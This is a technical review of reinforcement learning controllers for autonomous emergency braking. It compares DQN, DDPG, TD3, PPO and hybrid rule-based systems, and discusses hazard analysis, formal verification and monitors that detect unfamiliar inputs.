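The dissertation compares the agent with a plain DQN that used a camera. Over 150 episodes, the plain network had more collisions at first but earned a higher reward, and the author concluded that the two performed almost equally. The author credits double DQN with avoiding overestimation, but the comparison cannot establish this because the agents differed in both sensors and learning method. The dissertation reports training curves but no collision rate for a finished agent on new scenarios.

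### When the lead vehicle brakes hard

The closest thing to a hard-braking test of a DQN in 2025 or 2026 comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Beijing Institute of Technology. In *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making*, they simulated four dangerous situations in SUMO, including emergency braking by a lead vehicle. They compared a plain DQN, a double dueling DQN and PPO, which learns a policy directly instead of scoring each action. Their own method adds a small second network to PPO that proposes a safer action. The controller gives that action more weight when measures such as time-to-collision indicate danger.

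| Situation | DQN | Double dueling DQN | PPO | PPO with safety network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle brakes hard | 48% | 33% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Parked vehicle pulls out | 19.5% | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| Pedestrian steps out of a blind spot | 21% | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| Group of pedestrians crosses at a junction | 97.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 4% |

Both deep Q-networks had collision rates of at least a third in runs with a braking lead vehicle, compared with one failure in 1,000 for the Salento agent. The tasks were very different, however. The Salento agent followed a steady vehicle and chose its own gap, while the Beijing agents faced an emergency in every run. One network also controlled several cars at once, which is harder than controlling one.

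The double dueling network did better than the plain one when the vehicle ahead braked, but clearly worse when a parked vehicle pulled out or a pedestrian appeared. The large gain in the Salento study may therefore depend on the task.

The Beijing agents chose from 23 actions, 11 levels of acceleration or braking and 12 steering angles, and could steer only when they were neither accelerating nor braking. The cars with the safety network learned to change lanes around the obstacle in the first three situations. Behind the braking vehicle they averaged 14.05 m/s, slightly faster than the cars that crashed more. Their clean record is therefore mostly evidence that they swerved well, and a car with traffic on both sides would have had to rely on its brakes.

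Rates such as 31.5% are impossible with 100 runs, so each figure probably comes from at least 200. Zero crashes in 200 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 1.5%. In a later paper, *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025), the same group (Chen, Wang and colleagues) reported a 5% collision rate for the same method in this scenario. If that were the true rate, the probability of 200 runs without a crash would be about 1 in 28,000, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The two tests may have used different conditions.

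Chen and colleagues also criticise the earlier test because only the lead vehicle did anything dangerous, so the cars could easily escape. When they trained surrounding vehicles to get in the way without breaking traffic rules, the collision rate rose to 75% with one such vehicle and 85% with several. They ran this test on PPO with the safety network and did not repeat it with a DQN.

Other recent Q-learning work concentrates on smoother driving. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses a parametrized DQN, which combines a choice from a list with a continuous value such as an acceleration. In simulation, the car adjusted its speed to create a chance to change lanes, then followed the new lead vehicle at a safe, constant distance. In *Integrating cyber-physical systems with embedding technology for controlling autonomous vehicle driving*, a double DQN follows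 a conventionally driven vehicle using nine lidar readings and the car's speed, brake and gear. It aims to keep a steady speed and gap and to stay in the middle of the road. An agent can do well at all these tasks without ever having to make an emergency stop.

No DQN study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test an agent that can only accelerate and brake while following a vehicle that stops suddenly. The nearest equivalent uses DDPG, a method that can choose any braking force in a range. In *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, Chen, Gong and Yang (2025) trained the middle vehicle of three to avoid hitting the one ahead or being hit from behind. It succeeded in 99% of simulated highway runs in which all three vehicles slowed down. A method based on a US government guide to speed management succeeded in 36.77%, but such a guide is a weak substitute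 for a purpose-built braking controller.

Unlike the Salento agent, this agent receives an estimate of the lead vehicle's acceleration, so it can respond to hard braking before the closing speed has built up.

Researchers already run the missing test on conventional braking controllers. *Autonomous emergency braking optimal coordination control strategy for commercial buses* simulates a bus at 80 km/h, 40 m behind a vehicle that suddenly brakes at 6 m/s². A conventional two-stage controller gave a warning almost at once and reached full braking 1.62 s after the lead vehicle began to slow. If the bus had held its speed until then and afterwards braked as hard as the lead vehicle, the delay would have used up 36 of the 40 m. Repeating the run with a DQN at gaps of 20, 30 and 40 m would show how much of its safety comes from the distance it keeps and how much from its braking.

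## Is a deep Q-network better than fixed rules or other learning methods?

Studies have not yet shown that a deep Q-network (DQN) brakes better than a well-tuned rule or a learning method that can choose any brake force. The evidence is stronger for combining a learned controller with a rule. But few studies compare these options on equal terms, and some of the most impressive results are due to weak baselines.

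### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives every controller the same sensor data, simulated car and scenarios, so that only the decision step differs. Otherwise, a difference in results may have another cause. For example, the Hanyang and Turin agents differed most in their input, which was either the pedestrian's coordinates or a tiny camera image.

Researchers also need to put as much effort into tuning the rule as they put into the agent. A rule that brakes at a time-to-collision (TTC) of 1.0 s brakes too late at 50 km/h, so comparing an agent only with that rule mostly shows that 1.0 s is a bad threshold.

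Moving the threshold trades crashes against false braking, so the agent has to beat a whole range of thresholds. The figures below are invented.

| Controller | Collisions | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with an early threshold | 2% | 9% |
| Rule with a middle threshold | 4% | 3% |
| Rule with a late threshold | 8% | 1% |
| Agent A | 3% | 3% |
| Agent B | 3% | 8% |

Agent A is better than the rule, which has 4% collisions at the same rate of false braking. The rule should do better than Agent B if its threshold is set between early and middle, with about 3% collisions and only 6% false braking. But a study that used the rule's late threshold and counted only collisions would report that Agent B cut them from 8% to 3%.

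Learned controllers also vary from one training run to the next, even with identical settings. Researchers should train each method several times and report the spread, because comparing the best of five agents with a single rule makes the learning method look better than it is.

### How a continuous-action method picks a force

A DQN has one output for each braking level. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the continuous-action method in most of the braking studies, trains two networks instead. The *actor* takes in the situation and proposes a force. The *critic* takes in the situation and a force, and estimates the Q-value of that pair. The critic learns from almost the same target as a DQN:

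$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q'\big(s',\ \mu'(s')\big)$$

Here $\mu'$ and $Q'$ are slowly updated copies of the actor and the critic. The actor's proposed action replaces the maximum over a list of actions.

The actor learns from the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to braking. Suppose the actor outputs 4.0 m/s², which the critic scores at −5.0, and the critic scores 4.2 m/s² at −4.9. The estimate rises by 0.5 points for each extra m/s², so training shifts the actor towards slightly harder braking in that situation.

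This removes the jumps between fixed levels, but it doesn't guarantee a smooth ride. The actor can still output no braking at one step and full braking at the next unless the reward penalises it. DDPG also overestimates the value of some braking forces, because training pushes the actor towards whichever forces the critic overestimates. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) refines the method by training two critics, using the lower of their estimates in the target, and updating the actor less often than the critics.

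### The Istanbul comparison

Ercan's (2026) master's thesis at Istanbul Technical University, *Safety analysis and deep reinforcement learning implementation*, came close to the right design for this comparison. Ercan replaced the hand-written braking logic in a Simulink model of emergency braking with a learned agent, keeping the sensing and the vehicle model the same. Ercan then tested a DQN agent and a TD3 agent in the same scenarios, using the same criteria.

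The DQN earned high rewards in training, but in the tests it braked early and hard whatever the situation. The TD3 agent braked gradually as the risk developed and behaved more consistently. Ercan concludes that the choice of algorithm strongly affects how a learned controller behaves.

The DQN's behaviour shows why evaluations have to count false braking, because the DQN could have ranked first on collision rate alone. Its high training reward also suggests that the reward function penalised unnecessary braking too lightly.

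If both agents trained on the same reward, the reward can't fully explain the DQN's early, hard braking, because TD3 found a better way to brake. Unlike a plain DQN, TD3 can choose any braking force and guards against overestimating the value of its actions. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences was responsible. If the DQN overestimated the value of hard braking, a double DQN with the same list of forces might have fixed the problem. If the list was too coarse, adding more forces might have fixed it. A DQN doesn't have to brake early and hard, since the Hanyang agent could brake gently first.

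The thesis abstract describes these results in words, with no collision rates and no result for the written logic that the agents replaced. It is therefore evidence of how the two agents brake, but not of which is safer or whether either improves on that logic.

### Braking and throttle in one output

Dubey and colleagues chose DDPG in 2020 because real brakes can apply any force, whereas the Hanyang DQN had four braking levels. The DDPG agent outputs one number between −1 and 1. Negative values apply the brake and positive values apply the throttle, so the car can set off again after an emergency.

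Dubey and colleagues trained their agent for 2,000 episodes in each of two scenarios in the CARLA simulator, with starting speeds from 30 to 100 km/h. In one, a stationary obstacle stood 60 m ahead. In the other, a second car approached the same junction without obeying the traffic rules. An episode counted as a collision if the car came within 5 m of the obstacle, which left 55 m to stop in the first scenario. From 100 km/h, a car that slows at 8 m/s² after a lag of 0.3 s needs about 56 m. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could not avoid a crash from the highest speeds.

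The paper shows one test episode in detail. The car approached the junction, eased off the throttle, braked to a stop when the other car crossed, and then accelerated again. Dubey and colleagues say that the speed changed more smoothly than it would with the Hanyang levels, but they did not train a DQN for comparison and report no jerk figures or collision rate. A single episode also can't show how often the agent drives this way.

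Better support comes from a study they summarise, in which Fu and colleagues (2020) compared a DDPG agent that could only brake with a DQN and with fuzzy logic, a form of written rule that grades conditions such as "close" instead of switching at a threshold. They report that the DDPG agent performed best overall and exceeded a comfortable deceleration less often than the other two. This comparison addresses the question directly, though its weight depends on how well the fuzzy rules were tuned.

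*Applying Dual Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2026) still argues for continuous control, calling fine control of steering, speed and braking essential for smooth and safe motorway driving. But it compares one version of DDPG with another, so it does not measure the assumed advantage over a DQN.

### Watching the vehicle behind

A car that brakes hard for the vehicle ahead may be hit from behind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance*, Chen, Gong and Yang (2024) trained a DDPG agent to drive the middle vehicle of three. Its inputs were the gaps to the other two vehicles and the speeds and accelerations of all three. The agent gained 15 points for each step without a collision and lost 3,000 for a crash.

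The baseline rule braked at 7.5 m/s² when the TTC to the vehicle ahead fell below 1.4 s, regardless of the vehicle behind. In the tests, the vehicles travelled at 90 km/h with 16 m between them, and the leader slowed at only 3 m/s². The rule kept the middle vehicle from hitting the leader but not from being hit from behind. The learned agent avoided both collisions.

A rough calculation shows that the rule was crude because it braked the middle car harder than necessary. The TTC falls below 1.4 s about 2.2 s after the leader starts to slow. If the middle car then brakes fully until it stops, it ends up about 25 m behind the leader. The follower, which brakes by the same rule, would need about 11 m more road to stop in time if it is a car, and about 22 m more if it is a heavy vehicle with weaker brakes. Braking the middle car only as hard as needed to avoid the leader would have used some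 of the 25 m and left the follower much more space.

The agent's solution depends partly on the simulated traffic. It braked sharply early, which triggered the follower's emergency braking sooner. It sometimes accelerated during the last few steps, moving closer to the leader to make room behind. Braking sharply early works when the follower brakes automatically at a fixed time to collision (TTC), but it could be dangerous with an inattentive human driver.

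In the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues made the reward depend on both gaps. For each step without a crash, the agent receives

$$r = C - \left(\frac{f_1}{g_1} + \frac{f_2}{g_2}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gaps ahead and behind after adjustments for vehicle length and a minimum distance, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are weights. If the space between the outer vehicles is fixed, the reward is highest when

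$$\frac{g_1}{g_2} = \sqrt{\frac{f_1}{f_2}}$$

With equal weights, the car should settle midway between the vehicles ahead and behind. If the weight on the front gap is four times the weight on the rear gap, the front gap should be twice as long as the rear one. The paper's derivation inverts this ratio, so its formula gives the wrong balance when the weights are unequal.

Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 99% for the agent and 36.77% for the rule. They combined 20 decelerations of the leader, from 0 to 7.5 m/s², with 20 of the follower and ran each combination 100 times, for 40,000 runs in total. They counted a gap under 2 m as a collision. By their definition, the success rate covers only combinations in which the outer vehicles leave enough room for the middle one, so 99% means that the agent avoided nearly every avoidable collision.

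They also repeated the training with 30 random seeds, which few braking studies do, but reported one success rate without its spread across the 30 agents. The baseline was still the 1.4 s rule with its single braking force. The result is good evidence that a controller should take the vehicle behind into account, but weak evidence that the controller has to be learned, because no rule in the test had information about that vehicle. It also provides no evidence about false braking, because the reward has no penalty for unnecessary braking.

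### The Lund test of a rule and a hybrid

The Lund study comes much closer to separating the benefit of learning from the benefit of accounting for the vehicle behind, because its main baseline also accounts for that vehicle. Wang and colleagues assume that the three vehicles exchange data by radio, so the middle one knows its neighbours' speeds, gaps and braking limits. The baseline uses these data to calculate the total harm from each constant deceleration and selects the one that causes the least.

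The hybrid adds a learned agent and chooses between the two plans when the emergency begins:

1. The rule finds its best constant deceleration and the harm it predicts.
2. A program simulates the agent's braking step by step and adds up the harm from any collision.
3. The vehicle follows the agent if its predicted harm is no greater than the rule's. Otherwise it follows the rule.

Wang and colleagues trained their agents with SAC and PPO. The main test used 10,000 random scenarios, with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s (65 to 79 km/h). The middle vehicle could start braking after 0.5 s and the rear one after 0.8 s.

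| Strategy of the middle vehicle | Collision rate | Average harm per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Full braking does badly because the middle vehicle has the strongest brakes and starts braking before the rear one. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear vehicle needs 10.8 m more to stop, and no gap in the test is longer than 10 m.

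Many of the crashes were unavoidable, which partly explains why even the best rates look poor. If the first and last vehicles both travel at 20 m/s, the last one travels 16 m farther before it stops, because it brakes equally hard but starts 0.8 s later. The two gaps total 10 to 20 m, and the total is less than 16 m in about two-thirds of random draws. In those cases, the middle vehicle cannot prevent a collision. Wang and colleagues also vary the speeds and do not report how many collisions were unavoidable, so it is unclear how close the hybrids came to the best possible result.

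Most of the reduction in harm came from the rule. Replacing full braking with the best constant deceleration cut average harm by 23.7 points, and adding the SAC agent cut it by another 4.2. But most of the reduction in collisions came from learning. The SAC hybrid avoided a crash in 2,624 scenarios where the rule did not, about a quarter of the total. A single deceleration often can't avoid both neighbours, but a plan that changes over time can move the middle vehicle away from whichever is more dangerous at each moment.

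Some of this advantage may depend on an unrealistic acceleration limit. The published settings let the middle vehicle, which weighs 5.5 tonnes, accelerate as hard as it can brake, at 7 m/s². At 20 m/s that would take about 770 kW, several times what the engine of such a truck delivers. In one of the runs shown in detail, the PPO agent began by accelerating. A rerun with a realistic limit would show how much of the advantage remains.

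The hybrid is most useful when the agent performs poorly. In the separate test of 5,000 episodes, the PPO agent whose training Wang and colleagues had stopped early crashed less often than the rule but caused more harm. The hybrid had a lower collision rate (59.9%) and lower average harm (7.4) than either, because it used the rule's plan whenever that looked less harmful than the agent's.

The counts in that test are odd, however. The rule avoided a collision in 737 episodes and the agent in 1,263, a total of 2,000, but the hybrid avoided one in 2,005. A controller that picks one of two complete plans cannot succeed in more episodes than the two plans' successes added together, and it would come near that total only if the two plans almost never succeeded in the same episode. The hybrid may have switched plans partway through, or the runs may not have been identical. The discrepancy is tiny,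 but it makes the size of the hybrid's advantage in this test less certain.

The hybrid's guarantee also depends on how accurate its predictions are. In the simulator, the program that compares the plans uses the same equations that govern the vehicles, so its predictions are nearly perfect. If the rear vehicle braked later or less strongly than its radio message indicated, the plan with the lower predicted harm might cause more harm than the other.

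The Lund test is a fair comparison in several ways. The vehicles and scenarios are identical, and the rule has the same information as the agent. The test doesn't measure false braking, because every scenario is an emergency. It also doesn't include a DQN, so its results support combining learning with a rule but aren't evidence that a DQN is better than any alternative.

### A DQN that can overrule the rule

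The most direct evidence comparing DQNs with rules comes from Tsinghua University. *Stochastic pedestrian avoidance for autonomous vehicles using hybrid reinforcement learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a rule-based controller that has four modes: keep speed, slow down, brake hard and speed up. The controller estimates whether the car will reach the crossing point well before the pedestrian. If not, it picks a mode based on the distance left for braking.

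The DQN chooses among the same four modes, so its network can score the rule's choice and its own on one scale. The car follows the DQN only if

$$Q(s, a_{\text{DQN}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{rule}}) > 0.5$$

Here $a_{\text{DQN}}$ is the action chosen by the DQN and $a_{\text{rule}}$ is the action chosen by the rule. The penalty for a collision is one point, so the DQN can override the rule only when its predicted gain is substantial. At the start of training, the rule chose every action. The DQN then explored mainly in situations where the rule had performed poorly.

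Li and colleagues tested the controllers in CARLA on 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian who stepped into the road. Half of the pedestrian types walked normally, and the others moved faster and at unusual angles.

| Controller | All encounters | Normal pedestrians | Erratic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 94.4% | 96.3% | 92.5% |
| Rule with DQN | 98.8% | 99.8% | 97.8% |

The figures are the shares of encounters without a collision. Failures fell from 56 with the rule to 12 with the hybrid, which never failed in the 944 cases where the rule had succeeded. Such failures are still possible because the switch depends on the DQN's estimates being accurate, and their true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

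The DQN alone did worse than the rule. Li and colleagues attribute this to too little training, but the reward may have contributed. The printed formula subtracts one point for every step the car stands still, the same as for a collision, so training on it would strongly penalize waiting for a pedestrian.

The hybrid averaged 5.38 m/s and the rule 5.37 m/s, so the hybrid did not gain its safety by driving more slowly. This is a better check on excessive caution than most studies provide. But somebody stepped into the road in every test, so the speeds don't show how often the hybrid would brake for people who stay on the pavement.

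The rule also handled emergencies poorly. When the pedestrian was too close for the car to stop, it made the car accelerate to try to get past first. At the test's speed limit of 8 m/s, this happens when the pedestrian is less than 5.3 m away. From 5 m away, a car accelerating at the rule's 2 m/s² reaches the pedestrian at 33 km/h, while one braking fully at 6 m/s² would arrive at 7 km/h. A rule that brakes, with no learning, might have been enough in some of the 44 encounters that the DQN rescued.

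*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives the written part more authority by wrapping a double DQN in a *shield*, a check that stops unsafe actions from reaching the car. The agent had no collisions during or after training with either of the two shields tested. It drove about as efficiently as an unshielded double DQN, or better, and learned to stop proposing unsafe actions. These results show that a shield need not make the car slow or overcautious. The tasks were easy, though (driving straight and avoiding other vehicles on a straight road), so the results don't show that the car would cope with a sudden crossing.

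### The best case for each approach

The arguments for a DQN are that it is simple and that engineers can inspect its choices. Its list of commands can also include the rule's own options, which let Li and colleagues compare the DQN and the rule on one scale. Their hybrid took 1.79 ms per decision and the rule took 0.51 ms, so both leave ample time within a 0.1 s step. No comparison here shows that a DQN alone is safer than a competent rule.

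Continuous-action methods appear to brake more smoothly than DQNs, and both Ercan's test and the work by Fu and colleagues directly support this. Their advantage may not come only from the range of forces. In the Beijing tests of four dangerous situations, PPO and the DQNs chose from the same list of actions. PPO crashed much less often than either DQN when a pedestrian appeared, but it was only slightly better than the double dueling network when the lead vehicle braked hard. An engineer who wants to keep a DQN's short list of actions could therefore try another training method before switching to continuous actions.

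The case for fixed rules rests on their predictability and on the record of production systems on real roads. The studies that report large gains over rules do little to weaken it, because none of the rules they tested was a staged system with speed-dependent thresholds like those that carmakers sell. One rule braked with a single force and ignored the vehicle behind, another accelerated towards pedestrians, and a third crashed in most episodes at Mokhtari and Wagner's crowded junction. The Lund rule was a stronger baseline, and learning still improved on it, but only in emergencies where the vehicles had almost no room.

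Hybrids have the strongest experimental support, since both the Lund and the Tsinghua versions beat their own rule on the same scenarios. They let a developer use a learned controller without trusting it completely, but they need a second system and a switch that chooses correctly between the two. If the DQN in the Tsinghua hybrid overrates its own option by more than half a point, the car ignores the rule when it should have followed it. A shield avoids this error because it doesn't rely on the agent's scores, but it can only be as good as its written definition of an unsafe action.

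## Can dangerous failures be found or ruled out before road use?

A shield or a fallback rule limits the harm from a bad decision, but developers would rather find bad decisions before they sell the car. Random tests are likely to miss a failure confined to a small region of situations, and tests at fixed values can miss it however many times they are run. The Hanyang tests, for example, used time-to-collision (TTC) values 0.2 s apart. If a network failed only when the pedestrian stepped out within a particular 0.05 s band of TTC, there would be a three-in-four chance that the band fell between two tested values.

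Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, studied a neural network that steers an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but a mathematical analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. A program that searches for crashes, such as adaptive stress testing, would find such cases sooner than random sampling, but crashes may still be possible even if it finds none.

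### Working back from an unsafe command

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) needs no crash data. Engineers first list the accidents they want to prevent and draw the system as a set of control loops. They then list the ways each command could be unsafe, look for the causes, and write a safety requirement to address each cause. The table shows the four ways a command can be unsafe, using a brake as the example.

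| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The car brakes fully for somebody standing at the kerb, with another car close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts braking half a second after the last safe moment |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the road |

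*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned parts. Most analysed only the finished system in operation, although a fault in a learned braking controller may originate in training. Qi and colleagues therefore extended STPA's control loops to cover development and the layers inside the network. They tried the extended method, DeepSTPA, on the Hanyang controller.

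One analysis began with a familiar unsafe command, in which the controller fails to give the correct braking signal. It traced this failure within the network to a gap between the estimated and true Q-values. Possible causes of the gap include poor generalisation, a bad balance between exploration and exploitation, and rewards that come too rarely. The analysis also identified two possible human errors during development, an incomplete reward function and wrong training settings.

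The entry about the reward is the most useful one. An engineer who followed it up could work out from the published weights how little the Hanyang crash penalty depends on impact speed, though Qi and colleagues do not do this themselves. Their other entries are fairly generic. The safety requirements include a replay memory, which the Hanyang controller already had. They also list a convolutional layer that extracts too little from its input, but the Hanyang network reads 15 numbers and has no image to process. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower and more difficult. They do not support these ratings with a count of hazards or a check against actual crashes.

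Researchers in Istanbul have linked this kind of analysis to two standards. *STPA Enhanced Safety Study for AI-Based Automatic Emergency Braking System* (2025) combines STPA with cause tree analysis, which arranges the possible causes of each unsafe command as branches. Cause tree analysis comes from ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, such as poor camera visibility in fog. The other standard, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers uncertainty and inadequacy in AI models.

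Ercan used the results of such an analysis to choose a controller's braking actions, reward, training scenarios and operating limits. The DQN still learned to brake early and hard in every situation. Braking too early is one of the four standard types, so engineers can identify a failure in advance and still train an agent that commits it. Ercan argues that the record linking each hazard to a design decision helps to explain such behaviour afterwards. Testers can also use the record to decide what to look for, but they have to run the tests to learn how often each failure occurs.

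### Computing every state the car could reach

Formal verification checks whole ranges of situations instead of single episodes. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, applied it to an emergency brake they had trained with DDPG to stop for an obstacle. Their program starts with a range of speeds and distances, computes every braking command the network could give in that range, and applies them all to a model of the car to find every state the car could be in one step later. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If the TTC stays above a safe limit in every state, no starting point in the range leads to a crash within that time.

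The hard part is keeping the computed range close to the true one. Suppose the car's speed is between 10 and 11 m/s, and the controller brakes at 4 m/s² at the lower speed and 5 m/s² at the higher one, increasing linearly in between. After 0.1 s, the speed is between 9.6 and 10.5 m/s. A program that stores the ranges of speeds and braking commands separately must also allow for the highest speed with the gentlest braking and the lowest speed with the hardest, so it gets 9.5 to 10.6 m/s. The true range has narrowed by 10%, while the computed one has widened by 10%. After two seconds of such steps, the true range is 0.12 m/s wide and the computed one is 6.7 m/s wide, which is probably too wide to rule out a crash.

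Tran and colleagues avoid this with *star sets*, which store a range while keeping the link between each state and the command it produces. They used these to prove the brake safe and to map the entire region of starting conditions for which the proof holds. An older method that loses this link could not prove the brake safe.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation. Each unit in Tran and colleagues' network passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. If a unit's input could be either, the program has to split the range in two and follow both parts, so the number of pieces grows from step to step. Merging the pieces after each step takes much less computation but makes the result less precise. The proof also depends on a simplified linear model of the car, which they fitted to the CARLA simulator and then checked against it.

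Teuber and colleagues found a way to prove safety with no time limit. They start with a written rule that somebody has already proved safe, and then check that the network never breaks it. For a car that is closing on another one travelling at constant speed, a simple rule of this kind would allow the car to brake at $b$ for the next $T$ seconds if

$$vT - \tfrac{1}{2}bT^2 + \frac{(v - bT)^2}{2B} < d$$

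Here $v$ is the closing speed, $d$ is the gap and $B$ is the strongest braking available. The left side is the distance the car uses up if it brakes at $b$ for one step and fully after that. With a closing speed of 15 m/s, steps of 0.1 s and full braking at 8 m/s², holding speed for one more step requires a gap of at least 15.6 m. If the gap is only 15 m, the car must brake at about 3 m/s² or more. A network that obeys the rule in every state covered by the proof stays safe indefinitely, because each step leaves the car in another state from which it can still stop in time.

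The check covers all speeds and gaps at once. For an adaptive cruise controller, it took 47 to 300 seconds on a laptop processor, depending on network size and on how the program approximated the curved boundaries of the rule. If a network breaks the rule, the program lists every region where this happens, and developers can use the list for retraining.

The proof assumes a single lane and a lead vehicle that never changes speed, so it doesn't cover the sudden stops that emergency braking is meant to handle. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), where the lead car could speed up or slow down at any time, two learned cruise controllers braked too late or too gently and hit it. A verifier can account for a braking lead vehicle if given a limit on how hard it brakes, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Pedestrians are more difficult because,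 if the model lets a person at the kerb step out at any moment, no controller that drives past at 50 km/h is provably safe. The designers therefore have to make assumptions about pedestrians' behaviour that may not hold.

The other obstacle to verification is network size. In 2020, the best verifiers could not check any of the benchmark networks in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* within half an hour. The tools have since improved, and in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) verified an adaptive cruise control model with a method that was faster and more accurate than earlier ones over a wide range of networks.

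The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues checked had 270 units, compared with 390 in the Hanyang network. They came from an aircraft collision-avoidance system and select one of nine advisories by its score, much as a DQN selects a braking level. Checking each of the eight networks took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours, and six were unsafe in some situations. The analysis varied three inputs, while the Hanyang network has 15, and the worst-case computing time rises extremely steeply with the number of inputs. The Turin network takes 10,000 pixel values as input, which is far too many for this method.

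*Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), a tutorial, adds that overcautious calculations can make the guaranteed bounds too loose to be useful, and that the model usually differs from the real system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* likewise notes that a proof inspires confidence only if reality matches what the engineers verified. A proof that assumes braking at 8 m/s² does not cover a wet road where the car manages 4 m/s².

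### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can catch some conditions that neither training nor a proof covered, though only once the car is on the road. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a monitor for an emergency brake in CARLA. One network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a DDPG agent used that distance and the moving car's speed to brake. The moving car started about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h and was meant to stop 1 to 3 m short of the stopped car.

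The training images showed no more than light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. The simulated rain changed only the images, not the road's grip. On images like those used in training, the distance estimate was off by about half a metre on average. In one run with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 m and the car crashed.

Their monitor scores how strange each new image is and compares the score with those of 2,040 stored images. If only 20 stored images are at least as strange, the new one is in the strangest 1%. At 20 images a second, ordinary driving produces such an image about once every five seconds, so an alarm for each one would be useless. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only when many strange images arrive close together.

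Cai and Koutsoukos tested two versions of the detector, which score strangeness differently, over 200 episodes with various settings. Depending on the version and settings, there were 0 to 2 false alarms in the 108 episodes with familiar weather, and no misses in the 92 with heavier rain. The average delay was 12 to 21 images, or 0.6 to 1.0 s. The fastest setting without false alarms had a delay of 0.66 s, during which a car at 95 km/h travels about 18 m.

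These are good results from a small test. If each episode lasted about 7 s, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos show in detail, the 108 familiar episodes amount to about 13 minutes of driving, which is too little to tell whether the monitor would raise a false alarm every hour or every month. They also chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay. If they searched the same episodes, the results overstate how well the monitor would do on new ones. One version needed about 75 ms per image in its slowest setting, too slow for images that arrived every 50 ms. The other needed about 2 ms.

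A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can also raise an alarm when there is no danger. The near-side pedestrian in the simulated Euro NCAP runs walked more slowly than any in the Hanyang training, so a monitor on that agent's inputs might well have raised an alarm, yet the agent stopped every time. A worse problem is that a network can fail in a small region inside its training range, where the inputs are familiar and the monitor raises no alarm.

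Once the alarm sounds, something has to respond. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, let the alarm trigger the brakes directly. Their car braked if either an object detector or the monitor demanded it, and both ran on one small computer that processed four images a second. They scored each design by a risk figure:

$$\text{risk} = 3 \times P(\text{missed hazard}) + 1 \times P(\text{needless braking})$$

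Adding the monitor cut the risk from 0.634 to 0.210, a fall of 67%. The paper's figure of 42.3% is the difference between the two scores. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, which occurred on more than one image in ten. The images included heavy rain, so the rate on a dry day would presumably be lower. At five images a second, Yuhas and Easwaran found no combination of detector and monitor that the computer could run without exceeding the original system's workload.

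### Explaining a decision

An engineer who can see why a controller made a choice may notice a bad reason before it causes a crash. Sebi (2024), in *Extraction of Information from AI Design Decisions*, a doctoral thesis at Oakland University in Michigan, tried this on an agent that avoids rear-end collisions. The agent sits in the front car of two and speeds up when the car behind gets too close. Sebi trained it with DDPG, recorded its inputs and outputs in simulation, and fitted a straight-line formula to them:

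$$a = 0.137 - 0.3192\,v_{\text{ego}} + 0.3191\,v_{\text{rear}} + 0.0027\,d + 0.0725\,a_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $a$ is the commanded acceleration, $v_{\text{ego}}$ and $v_{\text{rear}}$ are the speeds of the front and rear cars, $d$ is the gap between them and $a_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative acceleration. The formula splits each decision into parts. Suppose the front car is moving at 15 m/s and the rear car at 20 m/s, with a 30 m gap and neither accelerating.

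| Part of the formula | Contribution (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Speed of the rear car | +6.38 |
| Speed of the front car | −4.79 |
| Gap | +0.08 |
| Constant | +0.14 |
| Commanded acceleration | 1.81 |

The agent mostly matches the speed of the car behind. Sebi lists the gap among the three dominant inputs, but it hardly matters, and its effect goes the wrong way. When the gap is 10 m instead of 30 m, the formula commands slightly less acceleration, 1.76 m/s². A rear car that holds its 20 m/s would gain roughly 12 m before the speeds matched, so it would crash if it started 10 m behind but not if it started 30 m behind. Sebi does not draw this conclusion, but the formula makes it easy to find, which is a fair argument for having a formula.

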